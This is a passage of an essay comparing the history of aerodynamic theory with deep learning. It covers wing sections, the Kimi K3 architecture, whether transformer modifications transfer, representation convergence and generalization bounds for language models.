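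Comparing the theory with experiment also depended on better wings. In 1913 the wing sections available at Göttingen were so poor that the researchers could show only that real drag was greater than the theoretical minimum. In 1915 they tried good sections and found that drag rose with lift almost exactly as the theory predicted. As with Watt's separate condenser, a change in design made the theory easier to develop.

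### Resistance in Britain

The standard British theory of lift assumed that air breaks away from both edges of a tilted plate and leaves a region of still air behind it. For a plate tilted at 4 degrees, this gives a lift coefficient of about 0.10, less than a quarter of the value from the German circulation theory. According to Chicago Reference's summary of Bloor's history, British experts resisted circulation theory for more than a decade even after they had discovered the failings of their own theory.

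Bloor attributes much of the disagreement to different mathematical traditions. In Flying's retelling, the British researchers were mostly pure mathematicians who had excelled in Cambridge's examinations, while the Germans came from technical schools that encouraged an interest in practical problems. The British had some reason to doubt circulation theory, because it ignores friction, and only friction explains why air leaves the back edge of a wing smoothly.

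British designers could have had a usable theory of lift years earlier if the country's leading experts had accepted an explanation with a known gap. Changes in wing design had little to do with the delay. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, had described the advantages of elliptical wings in 1907, as Air & Space's *The Perfect Airplane Wing* notes, and Prandtl used Lanchester's picture of the flow around a wing.

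### Stall, friction and the 78 sections

In thin-airfoil theory, lift keeps rising as the wing tilts further, but real wings stall. The theory also leaves out friction drag, so designers could not use it to choose between a thin and a thick section.

Prandtl had described the missing physics in 1904. Air sticks to the surface of a wing, and a thin boundary layer separates the surface from the free stream. Friction matters in this layer however small the viscosity is. Toward the back of the wing, the air slows and its pressure rises. If the pressure rises too steeply, the air in the boundary layer stops and reverses, and the whole flow breaks away from the surface. A sharp front edge causes this at a modest angle of attack, because air speeds up around the edge and then slows abruptly. A rounded edge lets the air slow more gradually.

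Boundary-layer theory also explained why a frictionless theory worked as well as it did. On a slender, tapering body the air slows gently and stays attached, so friction hardly affects the flow outside the boundary layer. Prandtl pointed out that these bodies also have unusually low drag, which is why engineers wanted them. Engineers looking for better wings therefore tended to arrive at shapes that the frictionless theory described well.

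The theory could explain stall, but nobody could yet calculate when an arbitrary section would stall. Prandtl wrote that mathematicians had managed to include viscosity in only a few especially simple cases. Engineers had to measure the rest, and by the end of the war Prandtl himself was in charge of a huge testing facility (Eckert, 2017).

The NACA made the most systematic measurements. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1935), in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, a reprint of the 1933 report, started from two successful sections, the American Clark Y and one from Göttingen. When the engineers straightened the mean lines and scaled both sections to the same thickness, the shapes were nearly identical. The engineers wrote an equation for a similar shape and varied the thickness, the camber and the position of the greatest camber. Each section's name gives these three values.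 The NACA 2412, for example, has a maximum camber of 2 percent of the chord, four tenths of the way back, and a thickness of 12 percent.

They tested the models at a Reynolds number of about 3 million. The results for four sections without camber show what thin-airfoil theory could and could not predict:

| Thickness (percent of chord) | Rise in lift per degree, as a share of the theoretical value | Maximum lift coefficient | Minimum drag coefficient, without induced drag |
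|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | 0.88 | 0.0065 |
| 12 | 92% | 1.53 | 0.0083 |
| 18 | 89% | 1.49 | 0.0108 |
| 25 | 81% | 1.20 | 0.0143 |

The theory was off by less than a fifth in the second column and made no predictions for the last two. For the NACA 2412, it predicted a zero-lift angle of −2.1 degrees, and the measured value was −1.8. Errors of this size were acceptable for many purposes. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers use experiments in this way to find out how well a theory will serve a designer.

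### Designing from data

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, studied how engineers make decisions with incomplete knowledge. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) includes a chapter on the propeller tests that W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley ran from 1916 to 1926. They systematically varied the propeller's shape and recorded its performance. Designers could then work from their tables without a theory that predicted the results.

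Another chapter, *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design*, which Vincenti first published in 1986, is about a wing section that had neither a sound theory nor a large set of data behind it. The inventor David Davis derived a family of sections from a geometrical construction that, in Vincenti's judgment, had no valid basis in fluid mechanics. Davis tested his models on top of a borrowed Packard car. When he realized that testing the whole family would take the rest of his life, he sat in a chair for three days and settled on plus one and minus one for the constants in his equations.

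In 1937 the California Institute of Technology tested a wing with the Davis section for Consolidated Aircraft. Its lift rose so steeply with angle of attack that the staff suspected an error, but two further tests gave the same result. At the lift needed for long-range cruising, it had about 10 percent less drag than Consolidated's own design, which used a NACA section. Clark Millikan, who ran the tests, could not explain the lift and worried that the advantage might be due to the model's small scale. Consolidated nonetheless chose the section for its B-24, which became the most numerous bomber of the Second World War. The Davis section then fell out of use and had little effect on later wings.

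The NACA's measurements had a much longer influence because they covered a whole family of wing sections. A designer could see how performance changed with thickness or camber and choose a section for a new purpose. Such data can replace a theory within the range tested. The thin wings of the early period show the risk of extrapolating beyond that range.

### The order of theory and practice

LeCun's statement that the airplane came before aerodynamics is too simple. The Wrights flew without using circulation theory, but Kutta had published his first results the year before.

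| Date | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1907 | Kutta and Joukowski on circulation; Prandtl on the boundary layer; Lanchester on elliptical wings | The Wrights fly with thin, curved wings |
| 1914–1918 | Betz's test of a Joukowski section; Prandtl's lifting-line theory | Fokker adopts thick wings |
| 1921–1924 | Munk's thin-airfoil theory and his theory of airship hulls | The NACA builds its compressed-air tunnel |
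| 1933–1940 | Calculation of sections from a desired pressure pattern | The NACA's 78 sections, the elliptical wing of the Spitfire, laminar-flow sections |
| 1945 | Robert Jones's theory of slender wings | Work on swept and delta (triangular) wings |
| 1960s | | Supercritical sections |

Theory did not always determine the design, even when it came first. The Spitfire, a British fighter with elliptical wings, first flew in 1936, nearly 30 years after Lanchester described the advantages of that shape. Its aerodynamicist, Beverley Shenstone, confirmed that designers knew those advantages well. But the immediate reason for using an ellipse was that four machine guns would not fit inside a thin wing with a straight taper.

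The history of wings gives little support to the objection's second premise, that theory succeeded because designs were stable. Circulation theory came before the thick sections of 1917 and the NACA family of 1933, and it applied to both. Like Carnot's theory, it was general because it left out most of the details. But the wings all had to have a sharp back edge, keep the air attached to their surface, and fly well below the speed of sound.

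Aircraft eventually flew too fast for the last of these conditions, that air is incompressible. Prandtl justified it by calculating that air is compressed by only about 3 percent in front of a body moving at 80 meters per second, or 179 miles per hour. The speed records in *The Design Revolution* rose from 127 miles per hour in 1913 to 298 in 1927. The approximation was still usable at these speeds, but it fails close to the speed of sound, where engineers needed new theory and, in time, supercritical sections. Prandtl had stated this limit in advance and noted that fast-moving propeller blades already showed the effect.

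Munk's 1924 theory of the forces on airship hulls remained useful after the age of the airship ended with the burning of the *Hindenburg* in 1937. In 1945, as Hansen recounts, Robert Jones of the NACA used it as the basis for a theory of slender wings, which helped engineers design delta and swept wings for flight near and above the speed of sound. The mathematics carried over because an airship hull and a slender delta wing are both long and narrow, so the air moves aside in much the same way as they pass.

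## What has changed and what has stayed in neural networks since 2012

Deep learning went through five major changes in the twelve years after 2012, whereas engineers changed their preferred wing section about four times in 60 years. The objection's third premise, that neural networks change much faster, is therefore true in one sense. But only two of the five changes were to the architecture. The other three changed the training regime and left the architecture mostly the same.

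### From AlexNet to reasoning models

AlexNet made neural networks the standard method for recognizing images when it won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the convolutional network, which had eight layers and about 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs, going through the whole set about 90 times. The correct label was not among its five best guesses for 15 percent of the test images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

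Engineers then added more layers, until they found that very deep networks did worse even on their own training examples. In December 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved this problem with residual connections. Each layer computes a change to its input and adds that change to the input:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

Here x(l) is the input to layer l and f_l is the function the layer computes. A layer that isn't needed can keep f_l near zero and pass its input along. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that gradients also travel back along this direct path without vanishing. Kaiming He's group trained a network of 152 layers.

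In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, designed for translation. The recurrent networks of the time had to compress all the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Attention removed this limit and let computers process all the words of a training sentence at once.

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI and others adopted large-scale pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) before being given a particular task. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them used only once.

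In early 2022 OpenAI described a way to train a language model on human feedback. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to produce answers the second network rated highly. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method.

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Developers train these models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check.

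Language model architectures changed little between 2017 and 2024, but a theorist who made assumptions about the data and the objective would have had to revise those assumptions three times. This supports Lipton's opinion that people pay too much attention to architecture.

Architectures have recently begun to change more. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra was a looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers several times. Critics worried that these extra passes leave no text for people to check. Looping dates from 2018. Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a small open model, Nanbeige 4.2, that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. OpenAI had not published Astra's design. Raschka thought it highly likely that the model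 used loops, but attributed most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

### The transformer of 2017 and Kimi K3

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can examine it in much more detail than they can examine Astra. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released its weights on July 27, 2026, and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

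The 2017 transformer and K3 have the same general plan. Both turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which positions exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The original had two stacks of six layers, one to read a sentence and one to write the translation, while K3 has a single stack of 93. Moonshot's engineers kept the plan but use a different version of almost every part.

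**Normalization** rescales the vectors so that their entries do not grow or shrink too much as they pass through the network. The 2017 transformer used layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Layer normalization turns the vector (1, 7) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes an extra RMSNorm in K3's feed-forward step, which keeps the numbers there from growing too large.

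**Position encoding** gives the network the order of the tokens, which attention by itself largely does not capture. The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each vector. Later models mostly rotated the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. K3 has no position encoding and gets the order of the tokens from its new kind of attention. Raschka knew of no earlier model of its class without position encoding.

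**Attention** has changed the most. In the 2017 version, every position t produces a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_i a(t,i) v_i, where a(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j)

This leaves out a constant scaling factor. The weight a(t,i) is large when the key at position i matches the query at position t. Each query is compared with every key, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

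In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which makes no such comparisons. These layers keep a memory of fixed size, a matrix S, and update it at each token. SemiAnalysis derives the central part of the update:

S_t = S_(t−1) − β_t (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

The term in parentheses is the difference between what the memory returns for the key k_t and the value it should return. The update is one step of gradient descent on the square of that error, with β_t as the learning rate. Suppose the memory is a single number, 5, and the key is 1. If the same key arrives with the value 2, simpler forms of linear attention add 2 to 5 and return 7 from then on. With β_t = 1, the rule above replaces the 5 with 2. Kimi Delta Attention also lets each part of the memory fade at its own rate, which extends the "forget gate" of the LSTM, an older recurrent network.

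Transformers displaced recurrent networks, but K3 now uses a recurrent memory instead of attention in three quarters of its layers. A theory of recurrent memory that looked obsolete in 2020 may therefore apply to current networks again.

The other 24 layers of K3 use full attention with compressed keys and values. SemiAnalysis guessed in August 2026 that Moonshot would eventually drop full attention, perhaps in Kimi K4. Moonshot did so in K3.1 Pro, 100 days after it released K3's weights. In K3.1 Pro, a small learned component in those 24 layers picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. In a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the longest that K3 accepts, that is one position in 512.

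**Mixture of experts** adds parameters to a network without using all of them on every token. In the 2017 transformer, all tokens went through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. According to Kimi, the Moonshot team that built K3, the model has 896 alternative networks, called experts, and selects 16 for each token. Two shared experts process every token. For any one token, 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, or about 4 percent.

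**Residual connections** are still used, but in a new form. Each K3 layer receives an average of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, weighted by attention scores, instead of a plain sum of everything that earlier layers computed. According to Raschka, these "attention residuals" require about 4 percent more computation in training and give a small but consistent improvement.

**The optimizer** is the rule for updating the weights. The 2017 transformer used Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent gradients. Moonshot moved to a newer rule called Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a unit and makes the update about equally large in all its directions. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's predecessor, describes using a modified Muon to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without sudden jumps in the loss. K3 uses another version, which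 independently updates each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer).

| Part | Transformer, 2017 | Kimi K3, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Layer normalization | RMSNorm | Adjusted |
| Position encoding | Fixed sines and cosines | None | Replaced |
| Attention | Full attention in every layer | Recurrent memory in 69 layers, full attention in 24 | Mostly replaced |
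| Feed-forward step | One network per layer | 16 of 896 experts, plus 2 shared | Adjusted |
| Residual connections | Plain sum | Weighted average over blocks | Adjusted |
| Optimizer | Adam | A version of Muon | Replaced |

Most of the new parts are meant to save computation. Raschka classes every changed component except the attention residuals as an efficiency measure. A theory of how attention computes its output would need rewriting for K3, but a theory of what networks learn from text might need much less revision if networks with the more efficient parts learn nearly the same things as networks with the old ones.

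### How widely designs differ

Kimi K3 is unusual, so it may exaggerate how much has changed. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the kinds of attention in a gallery of 101 open-weight designs. Only three use the 2017 version as their main mechanism, and one of those is GPT-2, from 2019. The most common replacement, in 65 designs, is a family of methods that save memory by having several queries share the same keys and values. Another 24 compress the keys and values, as K3 does. Recurrent or linear layers appear in 22 designs. Yet all but one of the 101 still have attention somewhere. The gallery is not a random sample and lists some families of models many times, but it shows clearly enough that developers have replaced the original form of attention almost everywhere and have hardly ever removed attention itself.

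Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers spread quickly. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists recent examples from Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM and describes a research trend that seems to be "getting adopted everywhere at once." Raschka notes that Qwen3.5 and Ling 2.5 pair different linear layers with different kinds of attention, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use a third kind of recurrent layer. Not everyone has adopted hybrids. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka (2026) covered in December in *Blog and Notes*, uses sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to nearby tokens.

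*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a theory of these hybrids, first came out on July 14, 2026, two days before Moonshot announced K3. The paper predicts what share of layers leading models will keep for looking anywhere in the text. K3's share was 24 of 93, or 0.258, which was typical for 2026 but just outside the predicted range. The broader prediction, that leading models would not give up such layers, held. But K3's attention residuals also let layers look back at earlier layers, which the theory did not cover. Another large model, previewed on July 19, could not be used to test the theory because its developer had not disclosed the layout. Secrecy would therefore hinder theorists even if designs stopped changing.

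### How much the changes matter

Researchers propose far more modifications than developers adopt. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues investigated why by testing more than 40 modifications in the same code, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most did not improve performance. The team suggested that many improvements depend on the particular code or task their inventors used.

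Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment with newer proposals and larger models. They trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, then compared their average scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the standard model three times from different random starting points.

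The standard model averaged 48.3 percent. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the 19 modifications were reliably better, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and five were reliably worse. At 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts with one of the two better versions. So most published changes to architecture seem to make little difference, and a theorist could safely ignore them.

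The experiment is less informative about the changes that developers adopt. The standard model already had RMSNorm, rotated position encoding and shared keys, so the most successful changes since 2017 were part of the baseline. The texts were only 1,024 tokens long, too short to show the savings that motivate most new kinds of attention. The researchers also did not tune the settings for each modification. Attention residuals lost 6.1 points in this test, yet Moonshot uses a version of them in K3. Another change to the residual path lost 2.0 points, yet DeepSeek uses a constrained version of it in its V4 models. A modification that fails under one recipe can evidently help under another. *An Addendum to Alchemy* gave the same warning about architectures and optimizers.

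A version of the standard model that replaced the exponential weighting in attention with a different function had a loss only 2.4 percent higher, but its test scores were 16 points lower. Even a theory that predicted the loss perfectly would have suggested that the change did almost no harm.

The switch to the transformer was a much larger change than any of these. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the computation that different designs need to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the lower loss of 2.5. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, but the gaps between older and modern transformers and between Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent stayed about the same at every scale tested.

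This distinction helps to show which changes a theory has to follow. A new part that saves the same fraction of computation at every scale changes only a constant in the law relating loss to computation, while one whose saving grows with scale changes the law's form. On this evidence, the move from recurrent networks to transformers changed the form of the law, but the refinements to the transformer up to 2025 did not. Nobody has yet published a comparable measurement for the hybrids of 2026. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training methods.

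### The argument from universality

Theory doesn't have to follow each design, and this is the best reply to the objection that designs change too quickly for theory to keep up. Simon and colleagues argue for a theory they call learning mechanics, which would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's average performance, from a mathematical description of training. They compare it to the branches of physics that describe a gas without tracking every molecule. They expect it to fail for many small or specially built networks, and they accept this limit in order to have a simple account of the large ones.

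Simon and colleagues argue for such a theory partly from universality. As practitioners scaled up their systems and settled on similar methods, the same phenomena began to appear in very different networks. If many systems behave alike, they reason, the behavior should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and it should have a simpler explanation than any single system does. They don't present this as an answer to the complaint about speed, but it does answer it, because a theory of what all the networks share would have a stable subject even while engineers kept changing the parts, as Carnot's theory did.

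Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when they have the same data, computation and training recipe. Simon and colleagues also cite an experiment on diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise. Two models, one convolutional and one a transformer, produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same noise, so they had learned almost the same function. This is stronger evidence of similarity than equal scores, because two networks can get the same score while making different mistakes.

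No learning method can succeed on completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit regularities that its datasets share. In many languages, for instance, word frequencies follow roughly the same mathematical law, and many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistics. New architectures do not alter these regularities.

The phrase "settled on similar methods" is only partly accurate, given the gallery of 101 designs. Even where it is accurate, the argument has a weakness, because if networks behave alike due to their builders using similar methods, a new method could end the similarity.

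### Whether networks form the same representations

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the most ambitious claim of universality, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations (the vectors their inner layers produce) grow more alike and approach a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

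To test this, researchers give two networks matched items, such as photographs to one and their captions to the other, and measure how similarly the networks arrange them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity.

Part of the problem is width, the number of entries in each vector. Many similarity measures combine every entry of one network's vectors with every entry of the other's. These measures give a score above zero even for two unrelated sets of random vectors. This false similarity grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items, so doubling the width roughly doubles it.

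Researchers comparing two neural networks usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between deeper networks will tend to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to match each photograph with the wrong caption. They repeated the calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items.

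It remained under a measure based on neighbors, which finds the k items closest to each item in both networks and reports the fraction that the two lists share. Chance gives an overlap of k/(n−1), or 1 percent for 10 neighbors among 1,001 items, whatever the width of the network. Image and text networks still agreed well above chance about which items were neighbors, but not about how far apart the neighbors were.

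*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later found somewhat more agreement. It measures whether two networks share the links that join all the items into one connected structure, which extends beyond local neighborhoods. This overlap remained after the same kind of correction and generally rose with the capability of the models. Agreement was much weaker when the measure also required distances to match.

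Simon and colleagues cite the result from Gröger's group and acknowledge that nobody knows the full extent of the convergence. The hypothesis seems to hold for relations between items but not for exact geometry. A theory that predicts which items a network will represent as similar could therefore apply to many architectures, while a theory that predicts the distances between items would probably have to be specific to one architecture.

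Even the shared relations may depend on how people train the networks. Earlier studies attributed the convergence to similar data, objectives and scale. If that is right, a new kind of attention should disrupt the convergence less than a new training regime would. Three of the five major changes since AlexNet were changes of training regime.

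## Generalization theory and the move to training on each example once

Around 2016, the main question in deep learning theory was why networks with many more parameters than training examples still do well on new examples. Classical statistics suggested that such a network would overfit, meaning that it would fit chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Theorists had not settled the question when pre-training made it much less pressing, because language models began to see almost every token only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. The question is now becoming somewhat more pressing again, because developers are running short of new text and have started to repeat what they have.

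### A bound on the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a network's loss on new examples minus its loss on the training examples. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on this gap, using only quantities that a researcher can calculate without new examples.

One simple bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, like the fraction of images a network gets wrong, and the n training examples are drawn independently from the same source. For a network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 images, the gap is below 0.007 with 99 percent probability.

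Training, however, picks a network because it does well on the data, and among enough candidates some will do well by luck. At most 2^L networks have a description of L bits, so the probability that the gap exceeds ε for any of them is at most 2^L e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The only other condition is that the researcher chooses the coding scheme before seeing the data.

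A typical small image network of 2016 had 1.65 million parameters, so describing it at 32 bits per parameter takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 training images, the bound on its gap is about 19. The loss cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless, or "vacuous" as theorists call it. It would have taken more than 18 million training images to bring the bound below 1.

Theorists therefore looked for measures of complexity that might stay small for large networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Other researchers instead studied the training algorithm or the size of the weights.

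### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas by training standard networks on images with random labels, so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and used the same networks and settings as with the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet, whose images belong to 1,000 classes.

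| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorized the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones. They could also fit images of pure noise. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the rest.

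These results ruled out several explanations. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum for any class of networks that can fit random labels, so it gives a useless bound, and much the same is true of the VC dimension. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one example can change a training algorithm's result. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network that generalizes from one that has memorized noise.

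Regularization also did not fully explain why the networks generalized. The term covers methods that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Turning both off lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 18 points, but the network still did far better than chance. Small weights did not explain the results either. In a simpler model that classified handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that a preprocessing step nearly doubled the size of the weights and halved the error.

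*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the logic of the experiment. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, training and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels is always high, so training error would have to be high too. It was almost zero, so even the networks that training can reach do not form a simple class.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces, such as the description-length bound. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them needs a description at least that long. The bound is then at least 1.07, so it guarantees nothing, which is correct for random labels. A network trained on true labels could have a much shorter description. But for the bound to match the actual gap of 14 points,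 the description of all 1.65 million parameters would have to fit in about 2,900 bits.

### Tests of complexity measures, and double descent

Researchers kept proposing measures, usually testing each on a few models. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 measures. Some failed surprisingly badly and others looked promising, though the promising results depended partly on averaging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 related measures and found that each had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

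This line of research continued after practice had moved on. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile, and it still uses evidence from networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Meanwhile, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error first falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again. The classical account of overfitting covers only the first fall and the rise, but large networks are usually well into the second fall.

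Part of the explanation is that a model at the peak has almost only one way to fit the data, including the errors in it. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may favor one that generalizes well. Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the solution with the smallest weights. Double descent also occurs in linear models, and kernel methods can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) credits Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues with a second form of double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again during the training of a single model.

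### When training loss is already test loss

Suppose the developer of a language model records the loss on each batch of text just before the network learns from it. If the text is new to the network, this loss is an estimate of its loss on new text. There is then almost no gap between the training loss and the loss on new text, so the developer does not need a theorem to bound it.

In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) argued that this had changed the field's central problem. Test loss is the sum of training loss and the generalization gap. When a large network is trained on a small data set, its training loss can fall to nearly zero, so the gap makes up most of the test loss. In language-model pre-training the gap is negligible, so developers lower test loss by lowering training loss, using bigger models and more text. In Xiao's experiments the training and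 test curves stayed together even when the models became 500 times larger and used 250,000 times as much computation.

If overfitting is not the problem, methods that work by preventing it should stop helping. Xiao tested three of them:

- An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, raised the accuracy of an image network on ImageNet from 70.3 to 76.4 percent. In a language model with 151 million parameters it changed the loss only from 2.980 to 2.975.
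- Image networks generalized best with a learning rate close to the largest that training could tolerate. The best rate for language models was far below that.
- Smaller batches gave better test results on ImageNet. Language models did best with batches of intermediate size.

Weight decay was a partial exception, since it lowered the language model's loss to 2.952. There was no generalization gap to close, so it must have helped in some other way, and Xiao left open how.

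The new problem was to predict what happens at larger scales. Xiao compared two training recipes, one of which was better in small runs and worse in large ones. Curves fitted to the small runs put the crossover at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops (one exaflop here is 10^18 arithmetic operations), but it came at 200 to 300.

Generalization theory studies the gap between training and test error. This gap stopped mattering once networks trained on each example only once, because such training leaves almost no gap. The change of architecture was not responsible, since convolutional networks trained in one pass through an unlimited supply of images would also have had almost none.

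### The same bound for a language model

The description-length bound has no term for architecture, so it applies as easily to a language model as to an image network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 for the best use of computation. Their results are known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained.

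| | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.65 million | 1 billion |
| Bits per parameter | 32 | 16 |
| Training examples | 50,000 images | 20 billion tokens |
| Bits of description per example | 1,056 | 0.8 |
| Bound on the gap, for a loss from 0 to 1 | 19 | 0.5 |

The language model has 600 times as many parameters, but its bound is no longer vacuous because it was trained on 400,000 times as many examples. The change in training regime made an old and very general theorem more informative than it was when theorists most needed it.

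This calculation treats tokens as independent, which they are not. "York" is much more likely after "New" than after most other words. Whole documents are closer to independent. If the 20 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be only 20 million examples and the bound would be about 17.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for language models by treating each document as one data point. They had to limit the loss, which can be arbitrarily large when a model gives the correct token almost no probability, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also trained the model to be extremely compressible. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they proved that the loss on new documents was at most 12.12 bits per token,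 compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

This made the model much worse. Its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was vacuous, at 70.76 bits.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a way to count tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. They used martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero given everything that came before. The difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss, given the preceding text, is such a change. This gave them non-vacuous bounds for models that people actually used, up to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2. But their theorem covers only new continuations of passages in the training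 data, not entirely new passages.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term in their bound is C ln V, where V is the vocabulary size and C is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. For a typical model with 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the whole bound is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative, though still far above the tiny gap developers observe.

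If every parameter took the same number of bits, C would stay constant as models grew, because the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. But Finzi and colleagues estimated that the information a model takes in grows more slowly than its training data, so both C and the gap should shrink. They acknowledged that their argument does not explain why models take in information so slowly, since it starts from the observed shape of the loss curve.

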